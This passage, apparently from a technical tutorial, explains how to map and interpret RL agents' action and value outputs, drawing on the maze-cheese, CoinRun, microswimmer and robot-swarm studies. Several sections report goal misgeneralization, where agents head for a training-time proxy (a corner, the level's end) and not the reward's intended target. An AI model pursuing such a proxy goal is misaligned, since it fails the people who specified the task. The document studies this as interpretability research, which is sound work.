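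In every training maze, the cheese was in the top-right 5-by-5 region, but in testing it could be anywhere. An agent that headed for the top right during training would usually have come close to the cheese, so the reward did little to distinguish "find the cheese" from "go to the top right and look for it there".

To draw a map, Mini and colleagues ran the network once for every open square in a maze, with the mouse on that square. Most of the difficulties with probes do not arise in this setting, because the mouse has no heading or speed, the network has no hidden state to supply, and the mouse can reach every open square. The probabilities behind the arrows are the network's entire policy for that maze, as in Sutton's gridworld. They apply only to that maze, so moving a wall or the cheese means drawing a new map.

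Turner and colleagues had started by watching videos of individual runs, but random action choices made the runs noisy, and it was hard to remember what the mouse had done in which part of a maze. Seeing the arrows for every square at once quickly corrected some of their mistaken ideas about the mouse. Near the cheese, the arrows usually led to it, but in one maze the mouse headed for the top right from only three squares away. Elsewhere the arrows mostly followed the path towards the top right, often stopping short of the corner. Turner and colleagues chose the mazes in the post because they were interesting, and warned that the selection is misleading because the mouse finds the cheese in many test mazes.

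In the post, Turner and colleagues withdrew a view they had held for some time, that the network has two goals, the cheese and the corner, and pursues one or the other. They had expected to find those two goals, so they had dismissed the mazes that fitted neither as exceptions. In one such maze, the mouse settled towards the bottom right. They still thought that the network had some kind of top-right goal, but no longer that its goals were just a combination of the cheese and the corner. The paper also allows for more than two goals, describing "at least two" objectives that depend on the context.

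Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested other simple interpretations by looking up the probabilities at single positions. One was that the network might just tend to go up, since it moved up with a probability of over 80 per cent when there was no cheese in the maze. But in a maze where going left brought the mouse a step closer to the goal, it went left with a probability of 96 per cent. Another was that the mouse might visit the corner on its way to the cheese. They tested this by putting the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese in the bottom left. The network moved down with a probability of about 51 per cent and left, towards the cheese, with less than 10 per cent. This counts against the second interpretation, and it doesn't look like an agent that simply stops at the corner either, though it is only one maze.

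*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the network's internals, and its findings fit the maps better than any of these simple explanations. It reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer, each a grid of units that respond to the same pattern, have a clear meaning such as "go up" or "go left". Following these channels leads to the cheese when it is in the top-right 5-by-5 region, but when the cheese is elsewhere, they often indicate the path to the top right.

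### From arrows to regressions

A few dozen maps can suggest what the network responds to, but they can't show how often. To find that out, the researchers needed a choice they could measure. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to the cheese and one to the top-right corner. The square where the two routes split is called the *decision square*. If the cheese is on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the researchers can't tell from that maze which of the two the mouse favours.

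They then used logistic regression to predict from a maze's layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 d_1 + b_2 d_2 + b_3 d_3)}}$$

Each d is a distance in the maze. A negative coefficient b means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when that distance is greater. The method penalises large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero.

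For the paper, Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239. They tried 11 features, mostly distances between the cheese, the decision square and the top right, measured in steps along the path or in a straight line. Six, used alone, beat the simplest prediction, that the mouse always gets the cheese. Three held up across further checks. The earlier post used 10,000 mazes, 8,000 to fit the model and 2,000 to test it, and settled on four features.

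| | Turner and colleagues (post) | Mini and colleagues (paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the regression | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "cheese" | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −2.786 | −1.405 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −1.084 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 |
| Decision square to top-right corner, straight line | +1.326 | not included |

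In the paper, using three distances to make the predictions reduced the share that were wrong from 28.6 to 17.6 per cent. No model of this kind could predict every run correctly, because the network samples its actions from its probabilities, so the same maze can turn out differently on two runs. Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze's layout influences which goal the network pursues, and this conclusion seems well supported. They also advise against interpreting the sizes of the coefficients, as opposed to their signs and stability.

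The strongest influence is the distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy of the paper's predictions from 82.4 to 75.9 per cent. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the mouse detours four squares to pick up cheese on its way to the corner. In another maze, where the cheese is farther from the corner, it won't detour two squares.

The number of steps to the cheese is harder to interpret, because the regression predicts whether the mouse arrives, not which way it turns at the decision square. A mouse that took the correct step 95 per cent of the time and never recovered from an error would complete a 4-step route 81 per cent of the time and a 20-step route 36 per cent of the time, even if it were equally inclined towards the cheese in both. (Elsewhere in the paper, Mini and colleagues use a path probability that corrects for length.) The maps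 help because their arrows don't depend on whether the mouse completes the route. The researchers compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but a longer path to the cheese in one of them, and the arrows showed that the network was far less likely to pursue the cheese in that maze.

### Does straight-line distance matter?

If an agent maximised its discounted return, its behaviour would depend on the number of steps to the cheese but not on the straight-line distance through the walls. In both regressions, however, the mouse was more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps. Turner had proposed testing for this effect before the project began, so the team did not find it just by trying out features. The paper's main text concludes that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it, although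 the network's input includes the whole maze.

The evidence for this is thinner than that sentence suggests. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, which makes it difficult to separate their effects. Dropping the straight-line distance costs 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, or about 7 mazes in a test set of roughly 1,050. Dropping the number of steps costs even less, 0.5 points, because each distance can largely stand in for the other. Mini and colleagues did refit the model on 2,000 random splits of the data and report that the signs of their three chosen features never changed. (One table gives the straight-line coefficient as +0.523, which contradicts this and is probably a misprint.)

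They also repeated the regression on 12 of Langosco and colleagues' other networks, each trained with the cheese in a top-right region of a different size, using about 550 mazes per network. The coefficients for the number of steps and for the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 12. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in eight, zero in three and positive in one. In the appendix, the researchers say they are more cautious about straight-line distance than about the number of steps, though they suspect both matter.

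The fourth coefficient in the post implies that the mouse is more likely to go for the cheese when the decision square is farther from the top-right corner. The post's authors had expected the opposite, because decisions in training usually happened near that corner. The coefficient was negative, as expected, when this distance was the only feature, but positive when the other three were included. Removing the distance from the full model made the predictions noticeably worse. They wrote that they were confused and suspected that their model was too simple.

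Geometry may partly explain this. A regression coefficient describes the effect of changing one feature while the others stay the same. If the decision square is farther from the corner but the cheese's distance from the corner is unchanged, going to the cheese takes the mouse farther toward the corner. A network that tends to move up and to the right would then reach the cheese more often, however it responds to the decision square's location. Mini and colleagues treated the feature as an artefact and left it out. Used alone, it predicted slightly worse than always guessing "cheese", and they found that any fourth feature they added to their three had the opposite sign from when it was used alone.

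### Maps of one network during training

All the maze maps so far show a finished network. An investigator who saves copies of the network during training can map each copy using the same maze and grid of probes, then show the maps in order as an animation. *Policy Trajectory Visualization*, a short post from the winter 2022 cohort of the research programme SERI MATS, does this for Langosco and colleagues' maze network. The arrows are again probability-weighted sums of the moves.

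The frames show that the network learned to avoid different walls at different times, such as those at the bottom right and the middle left. The post infers that the network can't be responding only to the mouse's immediate surroundings. If it were, two walls that looked the same from close up would produce the same output at every stage, so the mouse would learn to avoid both at once. This argument works only if the surroundings of the two walls are identical, which a reader would have to check on the maze. It isn't needed here, because the network's input is known to be the whole maze, but it would be a useful test for an agent whose use of its input is less certain.

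Maps of copies saved during training can show the order in which an agent learned things, which a final map can't. If the average score rises between two copies, their maps show whether the arrows changed everywhere or only in one corridor. Mini and colleagues subtract one arrow map from another to show the effect of editing a network's activations, and the same subtraction works for two stages of training. Subtracting the five action probabilities is safer than subtracting the arrows, because a policy can change from always staying put to moving left or right with equal probability while its arrow stays at zero.

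### Sorting many agents by their maps

Training the same kind of agent many times produces too many networks to compare by eye. Tovey, Lohrmann and Holm (2024), in *Emergence of Chemotactic Strategies with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem after training simulated microswimmers to find the source of a chemical in a fluid, as bacteria do. The swimmers had three shapes and many sizes and speeds, with 20 training runs for each size and speed. The successful swimmers' paths looked almost identical.

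Each swimmer's network received one number, the change in the chemical's concentration since the swimmer's last action. It chose among swimming forward, rotating clockwise, rotating anticlockwise and doing nothing. Because there is only one input, the action map is four curves, one for each action's probability. Tovey and colleagues computed these curves for inputs from −10 to 10 and joined each network's curves into one list of numbers. They then grouped the lists using *k-means*, a method that sorts them into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group are close together. They chose four groups and named the strategies by looking at the curves.

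In 83 per cent of cases the strategy was "run and rotate". These swimmers moved forward while the concentration was rising and rotated when it fell, much like the bacterium *E. coli*. Each rotated in only one direction, and clockwise and anticlockwise were equally common. Another 13 per cent swam forward almost all the time and sometimes rotated when the concentration was hardly changing. The remaining 4 per cent did nothing when the concentration fell. They were so small that the random jostling of the fluid turned them faster than they could turn themselves, so waiting was enough to point them in a new direction.

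A body-frame map shows behavior that a path can hide, such as a preference for clockwise or anticlockwise turns. A swimmer that turns the other way still reaches the source.

The percentages depend on the sorting method. Since k-means puts every network into one of the groups, it found no rare strategies. Tovey and colleagues found some by looking through the curves, including small swimmers that moved forward only when the concentration was falling. They also give a second set of figures, in which the 13 per cent becomes 7 and unusual strategies make up 6. These are shares of the variation among the curves, not of the swimmers, so the k-means figures better estimate how common each strategy was. Both methods give equal weight to every input between −10 and 10, including any that the swimmers never receive.

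The same approach would work for prey trained in the arena, where each network's map is a list of 1,681 turn rates. The two predators are placed symmetrically, so reflecting the arena from east to west leaves the scene unchanged but swaps left and right turns. If a(x, y) is the turn rate of a north-facing prey at (x, y), the turn rate of its mirror image there is −a(−x, y). Two prey that escape equally well, one by circling left and the other by circling right, could therefore have very different lists and end up in separate groups. That separation would be useful for studying handedness, but an investigator who isn't interested in it can compare each map with both the other prey's map and that map's reflection, and keep the smaller difference.

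## Maps of what the critic predicts

A value map is easier to draw than an action map because the critic returns one number at each position, which a single colour can show. It takes more care to interpret because the expected return depends on the policy, rewards and discount factor used in training as well as on the position.

In the full pursuit task of Mi and colleagues, a low value on the critic's map could mark a place where the prey is likely to be caught or just one where it would turn a lot. The prey receives a penalty of 1 for being caught and a penalty of 0.1 times its turn rate at every step. A prey that kept turning at 0.8 radians per second would lose 0.08 per step. With γ = 0.99, those discounted losses add up to 0.08 / (1 − 0.99) = 8, as much as the penalty for eight immediate captures.

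### From a high value to a destination

It is tempting to take the brightest area of a value map for the place the agent is heading to. Mi and colleagues do this in a second task, where they call the bright interior of a shape the robots' "desired destination". The inference needs four things to be true:

- The critic's estimates are accurate.
- The agent can reach the area without losing more on the way than it gains there.
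- The agent's actions follow the critic's estimates.
- Steps towards higher values lead to that area and don't stop at a smaller peak on the way.

The map shows the predicted return for an agent that is already at each position, so readers can easily overlook what the agent would lose by travelling there. If the safest spot in the arena is behind the eastern predator, a prey in the west may do better to stay where it is.

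An agent can also pass up a higher-valued square when the critic is perfectly accurate. Suppose a mouse earns 10 for reaching some cheese, γ is 0.99, and the mouse takes a 40-step detour although a 10-step route exists. An accurate critic values the next square on the detour at 10 × 0.99³⁹, or about 6.8. It values the first square of the short route at 10 × 0.99⁹, or about 9.1, if the policy would go straight to the cheese from there. When the critic is accurate, such disagreements between the policy and the critic show where the agent could improve by taking a different step.

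Nor does it prove much if an agent moves towards higher values. In a world without chance events, a fixed policy that receives no reward on the way has

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \gamma\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

along its own path. With γ = 0.99, the mouse's value therefore rises by about 1 per cent at every step of its detour, simply because the cheese is getting closer in time. It would rise in the same way for a mouse that had never used a critic.

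### How the critic influences the actor

Whether an agent's actions follow the critic's estimates depends on the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which belongs to a family known as policy gradient methods. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, give the basic update for that family as

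$$\hat g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{(s,a)} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - b(s)\big)\right]$$

The gradient ĝ is the direction in which to change the actor's weights θ. Q is the return after taking action a, and b, the *baseline*, is usually the critic's value for the state. Suppose two actions at some position lead to returns of 101 and 99. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the probability of whichever action the agent happened to take, by nearly equal amounts, and the small advantage of the better one emerges only over many samples. With a baseline of 100, the multipliers are +1 and −1. A badly wrong baseline of 90 gives +11 and +9, which makes the updates noisier but leaves their average the same, because

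$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, b(s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Ilyas and colleagues call reducing this noise the critic's "sole purpose", although they later ask whether it also does something else. In practice, the critic's errors can also affect the policy, because most PPO programs estimate Q partly from the critic's own predictions for later states. After training, the critic can be deleted without changing any of the actor's actions.

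*Deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG) gives the critic a more direct role. The actor outputs a single action μ(s), the critic estimates Q(s, a), and training changes the actor's weights to raise that estimate:

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, \mu_\theta(s)) = \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\; \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)$$

If the critic's estimate is −0.40 for a turn of 0.8 radians per second and −0.38 for a turn of 0.9, the update moves the actor's output towards 0.9. The update compares actions at one position, while a value map compares positions. The two are linked if the critic is consistent from one step to the next, so that Q(s, a) is close to r + γQ(s′, μ(s′)). Actions with high estimates then lead to high-valued positions, after accounting for the immediate reward r. The actor also learns to favour actions that the critic overestimates, so a DDPG agent may follow its critic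 closely where the critic is wrong.

### An actor and critic with different goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a PPO agent whose actor chose actions that did not match its critic's value predictions. The agent plays CoinRun, where it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

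The researchers compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. An attribution map based on the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the pixels highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. If it had followed its critic, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. In an episode they present as typical, the critic's value peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

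A value map of this agent would have shown a bright patch beside the wall, but that patch was never the agent's destination. The test doesn't show that the actor and critic disagreed on the training levels, where moving right always led to the wall and the episode ended at the coin, so the agent never had a reason to learn to stop. They diverged only in a situation that training had not covered, and value maps often include such situations.

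### Measuring agreement

An investigator can measure how often the actor and critic agree, instead of assuming that they do. In a maze, this means counting the positions where the policy's likeliest action leads to the highest-valued neighbouring square. A more general version includes the reward for the step:

$$A = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_a \pi(a\mid s) = \arg\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma \hat V(s'_a)\big)\right]$$

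Here S is the set of probed positions, V̂ is the critic's estimate, and s′ₐ is the state after action a. The bracket is 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. If a step ends the episode, only its reward counts, not the next state's value.

Leaving out the reward can reverse the ranking of two actions. In the full pursuit task, suppose turning at 0.8 radians per second leads to a state worth −0.25, and going straight leads to one worth −0.30. The turn carries a penalty of 0.08, so it scores −0.08 + 0.99 × (−0.25), or about −0.33, while going straight scores about −0.30. A prey that goes straight therefore takes the action its critic scores higher, even though it moves to the lower-valued state.

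A single percentage for a whole maze can be misleading too. A corridor offers only two directions, so a mouse choosing at random would agree with any critic about half the time there. In a maze of 60 open squares, one disagreement lowers the score by less than 2 percentage points, but a disagreement at the decision square can determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. It is better to report decision squares separately and to give the value difference at each disagreement, since a disagreement over a near tie means little.

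The maze agent would be a natural test case, because it has few positions and its actor and critic are two outputs of one network. In their 2023 blog post, Mini and colleagues said they were looking forward to releasing work on computing the agreement between these two outputs. Neither the post nor the discussion below it gives a figure.

Neighbouring points are a poor guide to the prey's choices in the arena. In Mi and colleagues' equations, a turn changes the prey's heading after one step, its velocity after two and its position only after three. The prey's possible next states therefore differ in heading, which the slice holds fixed. To measure agreement, an investigator would have to simulate a left turn, a right turn and no turn, hold each for several steps, and compare the rewards and the critic's values at the end.

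Some systems are designed so that the agent always heads for the highest value on the map. In *Multi-Agent Routing Value Iteration Network*, Sykora, Ren and Urtasun (2020) coordinate a fleet of vehicles that must drive along every street of a city to map it. Each vehicle's network gives a score, called a value, to every street segment that still needs a visit, converts the scores into probabilities, and selects the most probable segment as the next destination. The brightest segment on a map of these scores is therefore where the vehicle is going. But the scores need not equal an expected return, particularly if the network learned by imitating a route planner, one of the two training methods the researchers explored. A PPO critic, by contrast, is trained to predict the return, but the agent need not move toward the position with the highest value.

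### Robots that fill a shape

Mi and colleagues' main evidence from value maps comes from a task in which simulated robots spread out to fill a target shape. The program divides the shape into small cells and counts a cell as occupied when a robot is close to its centre. Each robot observes its own state, its neighbours' relative states, the direction and distance to a target cell, and the relative positions of unoccupied cells within its sensing range.

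A robot receives a reward of 1 at each step on which it is inside the shape, is not colliding with another robot, and satisfies a condition meant to spread the robots out. Otherwise it receives 0. The last condition is

$$\left| \frac{\sum_k \rho_k\, p_k}{\sum_k \rho_k} - p_i \right| \le 0.05, \qquad \rho_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\, |p_k - p_i|}{r_{\text{sense}}}\right)$$

Here pᵢ is the robot's position, and the pₖ are the positions of the cells it observes. The weight ρ is 1 for a cell at the robot's own position, 0.5 for one halfway to the limit of its sensing range, and 0 at the limit. A robot can satisfy the condition if the free cells are spread evenly around it, but not if they are all on one side.

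The researchers trained the robots for 3,000 episodes of 200 steps with MADDPG, a version of DDPG for several agents, and changed the target shape during training. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that met all the conditions at every step would collect a discounted reward of about 87 in one episode. A value in this task is therefore roughly a discounted count of future successful steps.

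The researchers used a virtual robot to map the critic for two target shapes, a five-pointed star and the letter "B". For both shapes, the values were high in the empty centre at first, and the peak moved to the boundary as robots filled the centre. They also averaged the critic's output inside and outside the shape at each time, once over all positions and once over the highest 10 per cent of values. The overall average inside started far above the average outside and fell as robots moved in, while the values outside stayed low. For the star, the average of the top 10 per cent stayed higher inside than outside.

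For the "B", they also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the robots' observations, and the pattern was similar. If the observations are in the same units as the positions, the noise's standard deviation is twice the reward's tolerance of 0.05, so the test was fairly severe. But the star had no noise, so both the shape and the noise differed between the two tests. The results suggest that the pattern holds under both changes, but they don't separate the effect of one from the other.

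The higher values inside the shape show that the critic learned a basic feature of the reward, which is zero outside the shape. The change over time is more informative, because the critic must also have responded to where the other robots were. Mi and colleagues write that the high values draw the robots inward and later encourage them to explore the boundary, but they compared the critic's output with the outline of the shape, not with the robots' movements, so whether the values guide the robots remains open. The claim is more plausible here than it would be for a PPO agent, because MADDPG trains each actor to raise its critic's estimate. Testing it would require measuring how well the robots' actions agree with the values at their own positions, for example by counting how often a robot's chosen force points towards higher values.

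The falling values may also be partly a product of the method. The virtual robot is an extra one. In a shape that is already full, it has nowhere to go without crowding or hitting a robot that is there, so an accurate critic should give it a low value. The robots already in place may be collecting a reward of 1 at every step. The late maps could thus be darkest exactly where the real robots are doing best. Removing one real robot and mapping the vacancy and its surroundings would show what the robots themselves can expect. (Mi and colleagues' comparison of critic values near the walls of the pursuit arena avoids this problem, since it hypothetically moves existing prey.)

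### When the critic needs every agent's input

MADDPG also makes it unclear what the value at a probed position is. In the standard version, each actor receives only its own agent's observation, but each critic is *centralised*, which means that during training it receives the observations and actions of all N agents:

$$Q_i(o_1, \dots, o_N,\; a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

This helps training, because the other agents' behaviour no longer looks like random changes in the world. But the probe's position determines only part of the critic's input, so the map's value at that position is undefined until somebody chooses the rest.

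In the arena, a centralised critic for the prey would take three observations and three actions. Suppose the real prey is in the far north-east, and the probe moves it to (0.5, 0), just west of the eastern predator. If the investigator keeps the predators' recorded observations and actions, the eastern predator still observes a prey to its north-east and turns that way. The critic may then return, say, −0.3, although capture is nearly certain. If the investigator instead recomputes both predators' observations for the prey's new position and runs their policies to get new actions, the eastern predator turns west and the value might be −0.9.

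The rebuilt version is closer to what the critic received in training, because all its inputs describe the same moment. The predators still don't chase the probe, because the program computes their reactions but never carries them out.

Adding an invisible extra robot works poorly with this kind of critic. The network has slots for only N agents, so adding one means replacing another. The remaining robots' observations would also omit the added robot even when it is beside them, which never happens in training.

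Mi and colleagues write that they feed the virtual robot's observations into the trained networks, but they don't state what the critic received for the other robots' observations or for any robot's actions. If each critic takes only one robot's observation and action, which would be unusual for MADDPG, then only that robot's action is unspecified. If the critics are centralised, the peak's movement from centre to boundary could depend partly on how they filled in the missing inputs. Drawing the maps with two different choices for those inputs would show how much.

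### Checking the critic against returns

A value map makes a prediction that anyone with the simulator can test. The investigator starts M episodes at a probed position, with the same heading, speed and surroundings as in the slice, lets all the agents act, and averages the discounted returns:

$$\bar G(s) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} G^{(m)}(s)$$

If the critic is accurate, V̂(s) should match this average to within sampling error. Suppose the critic predicts −0.40 at (0.5, 0), and 100 episodes from there have a mean return of −0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4 / √100 = 0.04, so the prediction is more than five standard errors too high. Testing all 1,681 grid points this way would take 168,100 episodes, but testing 50 well-spread points would take only 5,000.

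The returns must use the same rewards and discount factor as training. Many PPO programs, including Ilyas and colleagues', rescale rewards during training, so the critic's output is in the rescaled units. The episodes must also run long enough. With γ = 0.99, stopping after 200 steps leaves out rewards that still carry up to 13 per cent of their full weight. If the critic takes actions as inputs, each episode must start with the action the critic was given.

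Ilyas and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2018, though on states from the agents' own runs rather than at chosen positions. They trained agents to control simulated walking and hopping bodies, using PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO. The critics were trained to match a target built from the previous critic's predictions and the latest rewards, and their error on that target was small even on state–action pairs held out from training. Their error against the actual returns was also small on the training pairs, but it was about 50 per cent on the held-out pairs.

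The held-out figure is the relevant one for maps, because most probed positions are not among the states that the critic has just trained on. It may still be too favourable, because the held-out pairs came from situations that the agents had reached by themselves. The effect of such an error on a map depends on its form. A critic that overstated every value by half would still produce the correct pattern of light and dark, but errors of the same size that varied from place to place could move the peaks. An investigator should therefore check the size of the critic's errors and whether its values put the tested positions in the same order as the actual returns.

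Agents can perform well with such a critic. Ilyas and colleagues found that the critics reduced the noise in the updates much less than an accurate value function would have, yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward. An agent's good score is weak evidence that its critic is accurate. These results come from two algorithms and small networks (two hidden layers of 64 units), and they don't establish an error rate for later agents.

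Without a comparison against returns, it can be hard to tell whether a critic has failed. The 2024 progress report *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, by Dumas, Laurito and colleagues, describes PPO agents that played Pong against each other. The critic's values stayed mostly even until the ball had passed the agent, and the researchers took this to mean that the critic estimated state values poorly. They may be right, since an accurate critic's value should drop as soon as the paddle can no longer reach the ball. But between two equally good players, the expected return is about even for most of a rally. Replaying some rallies many times from shortly before a miss would settle the question, because the returns would show whether the point was already lost.

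## Finding sharp transitions with spatial gradients

Across most of an action map, neighbouring positions have nearly the same colour. The places worth finding are those where the colour changes quickly, because a small shift in position there changes what the agent does. A colour scale can exaggerate such an edge or hide it, so it helps to compute how sharp the edge is. The *spatial gradient magnitude* is the change in the map's output per unit of distance, in the direction of fastest change:

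$$g(x,y) = \sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial y}\right)^2}$$

An investigator can estimate both derivatives from neighbouring probes. With a grid spacing of h, the *central difference* for the x direction is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} \approx \frac{a(x+h,\,y) - a(x-h,\,y)}{2h}$$

and the one for y has the same form. In the arena, h is 0.1. Suppose the north-facing prey's turn rate is 0.78 radians per second at (0.4, 0) and 0.82 at (0.6, 0). At (0.5, 0) the gradient in x is then 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2. Midway between the predators, the turn rate might go from −0.8 at (−0.1, 0) to +0.8 at (0.1, 0), which gives 1.6 / 0.2 = 8. If the same happens all along x = 0, a map of the gradient shows a bright line from north to south. That line is the predators' *Voronoi boundary*, the set of points whose two nearest predators are equally far away.

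The central difference does not use the output at the point itself. If three successive probes return 0, 1 and 0, the estimated gradient at the middle one is zero, so a stripe one probe wide appears as two lines with a dark gap between them. The action map is therefore worth keeping next to the gradient map.

### Policies that choose among a few moves

Subtraction makes no sense when the outputs are moves such as left and up. For these policies, an investigator can compare the action probabilities at neighbouring positions s and s′ using the *total variation distance*:

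$$D(s,s') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s')\right|$$

The total variation distance D is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two positions have no possible move in common. Suppose the policy gives right 0.6, left 0.1, up 0.2, down 0.05 and staying put 0.05 at one square, and right 0.1, left 0.05, up 0.75, down 0.05 and staying put 0.05 at the next. The differences are 0.5, 0.05, 0.55, 0 and 0, and D is half their sum, 0.55, meaning that 55 per cent of the probability has moved to other actions. Total variation also detects changes that arrows miss. For example, the distance between an even left–right split and an even up–down split is 1.

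In a maze, many high distances occur simply because a corridor bends. When the mouse switches from going right to going up at a bend, D is close to 1 even though the mouse is still heading to the same destination. The decision squares, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, are better places to look for a change of goal.

### What the height of a peak depends on

Suppose the turn rate is −1 everywhere west of a line and +1 everywhere east of it. With grid spacing h, the central difference at the line is 2/(2h), or 1/h, so the same policy has an estimated peak of 10, 20 or 40 at spacings of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.025. The smooth function tanh(10x) also rises from −1 to +1, but over a few tenths of a unit, so its estimated peak approaches its true maximum slope of 10 as the grid gets finer.

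| Grid spacing | Step from −1 to +1 | tanh(10x) | tanh(100x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 9.2 | 20.0 |
| 0.025 | 40 | 9.8 | 39.5 |
| 0.0125 | 80 | 9.9 | 67.9 |
| 0.00625 | 160 | 10.0 | 88.7 |

We can tell a gradual change from a sharp one by refining the grid and checking whether the peak keeps growing. If it levels off, the policy changes gradually, and the value it settles at is the slope. If it doubles whenever the spacing halves, the change is too narrow for the grid to resolve. The curve in the last column, tanh(100x), is smooth, but it is almost indistinguishable from a step at the first three spacings, so stopping there would be misleading. Refinement can put an upper limit on the width of a transition, but it can't prove that the width is zero.

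Refining the whole map also takes many more probes. The arena needs 6,561 at a spacing of 0.05 and 25,921 at 0.025, up from 1,681. Bisection between two neighbouring probes on either side of the edge takes far fewer. It queries the point halfway between them, keeps the half with the larger difference, and repeats. Ten queries narrow an interval of 0.1 to about 0.0001. The difference across the interval stays at 2 for a true step and shrinks towards zero for a smooth curve.

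The ratio between a peak and its surroundings also depends on the probe spacing h, because halving h doubles the peak at a step but leaves the gradient in smooth regions unchanged. The peak also depends on the difference formula. Subtracting adjacent probes and dividing by h, instead of taking the central difference, gives 20, 40 and 80 for the step at the first three spacings.

### A jump has to enter through the observation

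The structure of the network can settle what refinement can't. A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple function such as tanh or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. All of these are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output, and a chain of continuous functions is itself continuous. An action map is such a network applied to an observation:

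$$a(x,y) = f\big(o(x,y)\big)$$

Here o is the observation built for a probe at (x, y), and f is the network. If o changes gradually with position, so does the network's raw output a. A true jump in a must therefore come from a jump in o.

Continuous outputs can still be steep. A network of this kind has some constant L for which

$$|f(o) - f(o')| \le L\,\|o - o'\|$$

and training can make L large. Moving the probe also changes many inputs at once. In the full pursuit task, a move of length d shifts the prey's own position and up to twelve relative positions by d each, so the observation changes by as much as √13 × d, or about 3.6d. A continuous network can thus turn a small move into a large change of action, although the peak will level off on a fine enough grid.

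Observations can jump for several reasons, and each produces edges in predictable places. One reason is a limited sensing range. Suppose the prey in the arena observes predators only within 1.5 units. At (−0.49, 0), the eastern predator's entry is (1.49, 0). At (−0.51, 0), the predator is out of range, and if the designers fill unused entries with zeros, its entry becomes (0, 0), the same as for a predator exactly on top of the prey. The map could then show a circle of radius 1.5 around each predator, caused more by the sensor than by any plan to escape.

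Angles can also cause spurious jumps. If the designers encode each predator's bearing relative to the prey's heading, from −180 to 180 degrees, the value jumps between 180 and −180 when the predator passes directly behind the prey. A north-facing probe has a predator directly behind it when it is due north of that predator, so the map could show a spurious line running north from each one. Encoding the sine and cosine of the bearing avoids this jump. When the output is a heading, the gradient calculation must also account for wraparound, since 179 and −179 degrees are only 2 degrees apart, but plain subtraction gives 358.

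An arena with connected edges, where an agent that leaves on one side reappears on the other, has a similar problem. If the agent's position relative to the predator is always measured the shorter way round, it switches sign halfway around the arena from the predator.

Choosing an action from the network's output can also create jumps. Suppose the probability of turning left rises from 0.49 to 0.51 between two neighbouring probes, while the probability of turning right falls by the same amount. The total variation distance is only 0.02. But if the program always takes the most likely action, the prey turns right at one point and left at the other, so a map of its actions shows a sharp edge that a map of its probabilities doesn't.

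### Sorted neighbours

The remaining source of jumps is the order in which the observation lists other agents. An ordinary feed-forward network has a fixed set of inputs, so each neighbour needs a slot. *SPECTra* (2025), which describes a multi-agent system without such slots, points out that n agents can be listed in n! orders. For six predators, that gives 720 lists of the same scene. Sorting the agents by distance leaves one list, but when one neighbour becomes closer than another, their entries suddenly swap slots.

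A different sorting rule can't remove the problem. *FSPool* (2019) proves that any rule for turning a set of points in two or more dimensions into an ordered list must jump somewhere, if the list depends only on the set. The proof uses two points on opposite sides of a circle. When both rotate half a turn around the circle, they swap places, so the set is the same as at the start and the list must be too. But if the list had changed gradually, each entry would have followed its own point and would now contain the opposite position, so the list must have jumped during the turn.

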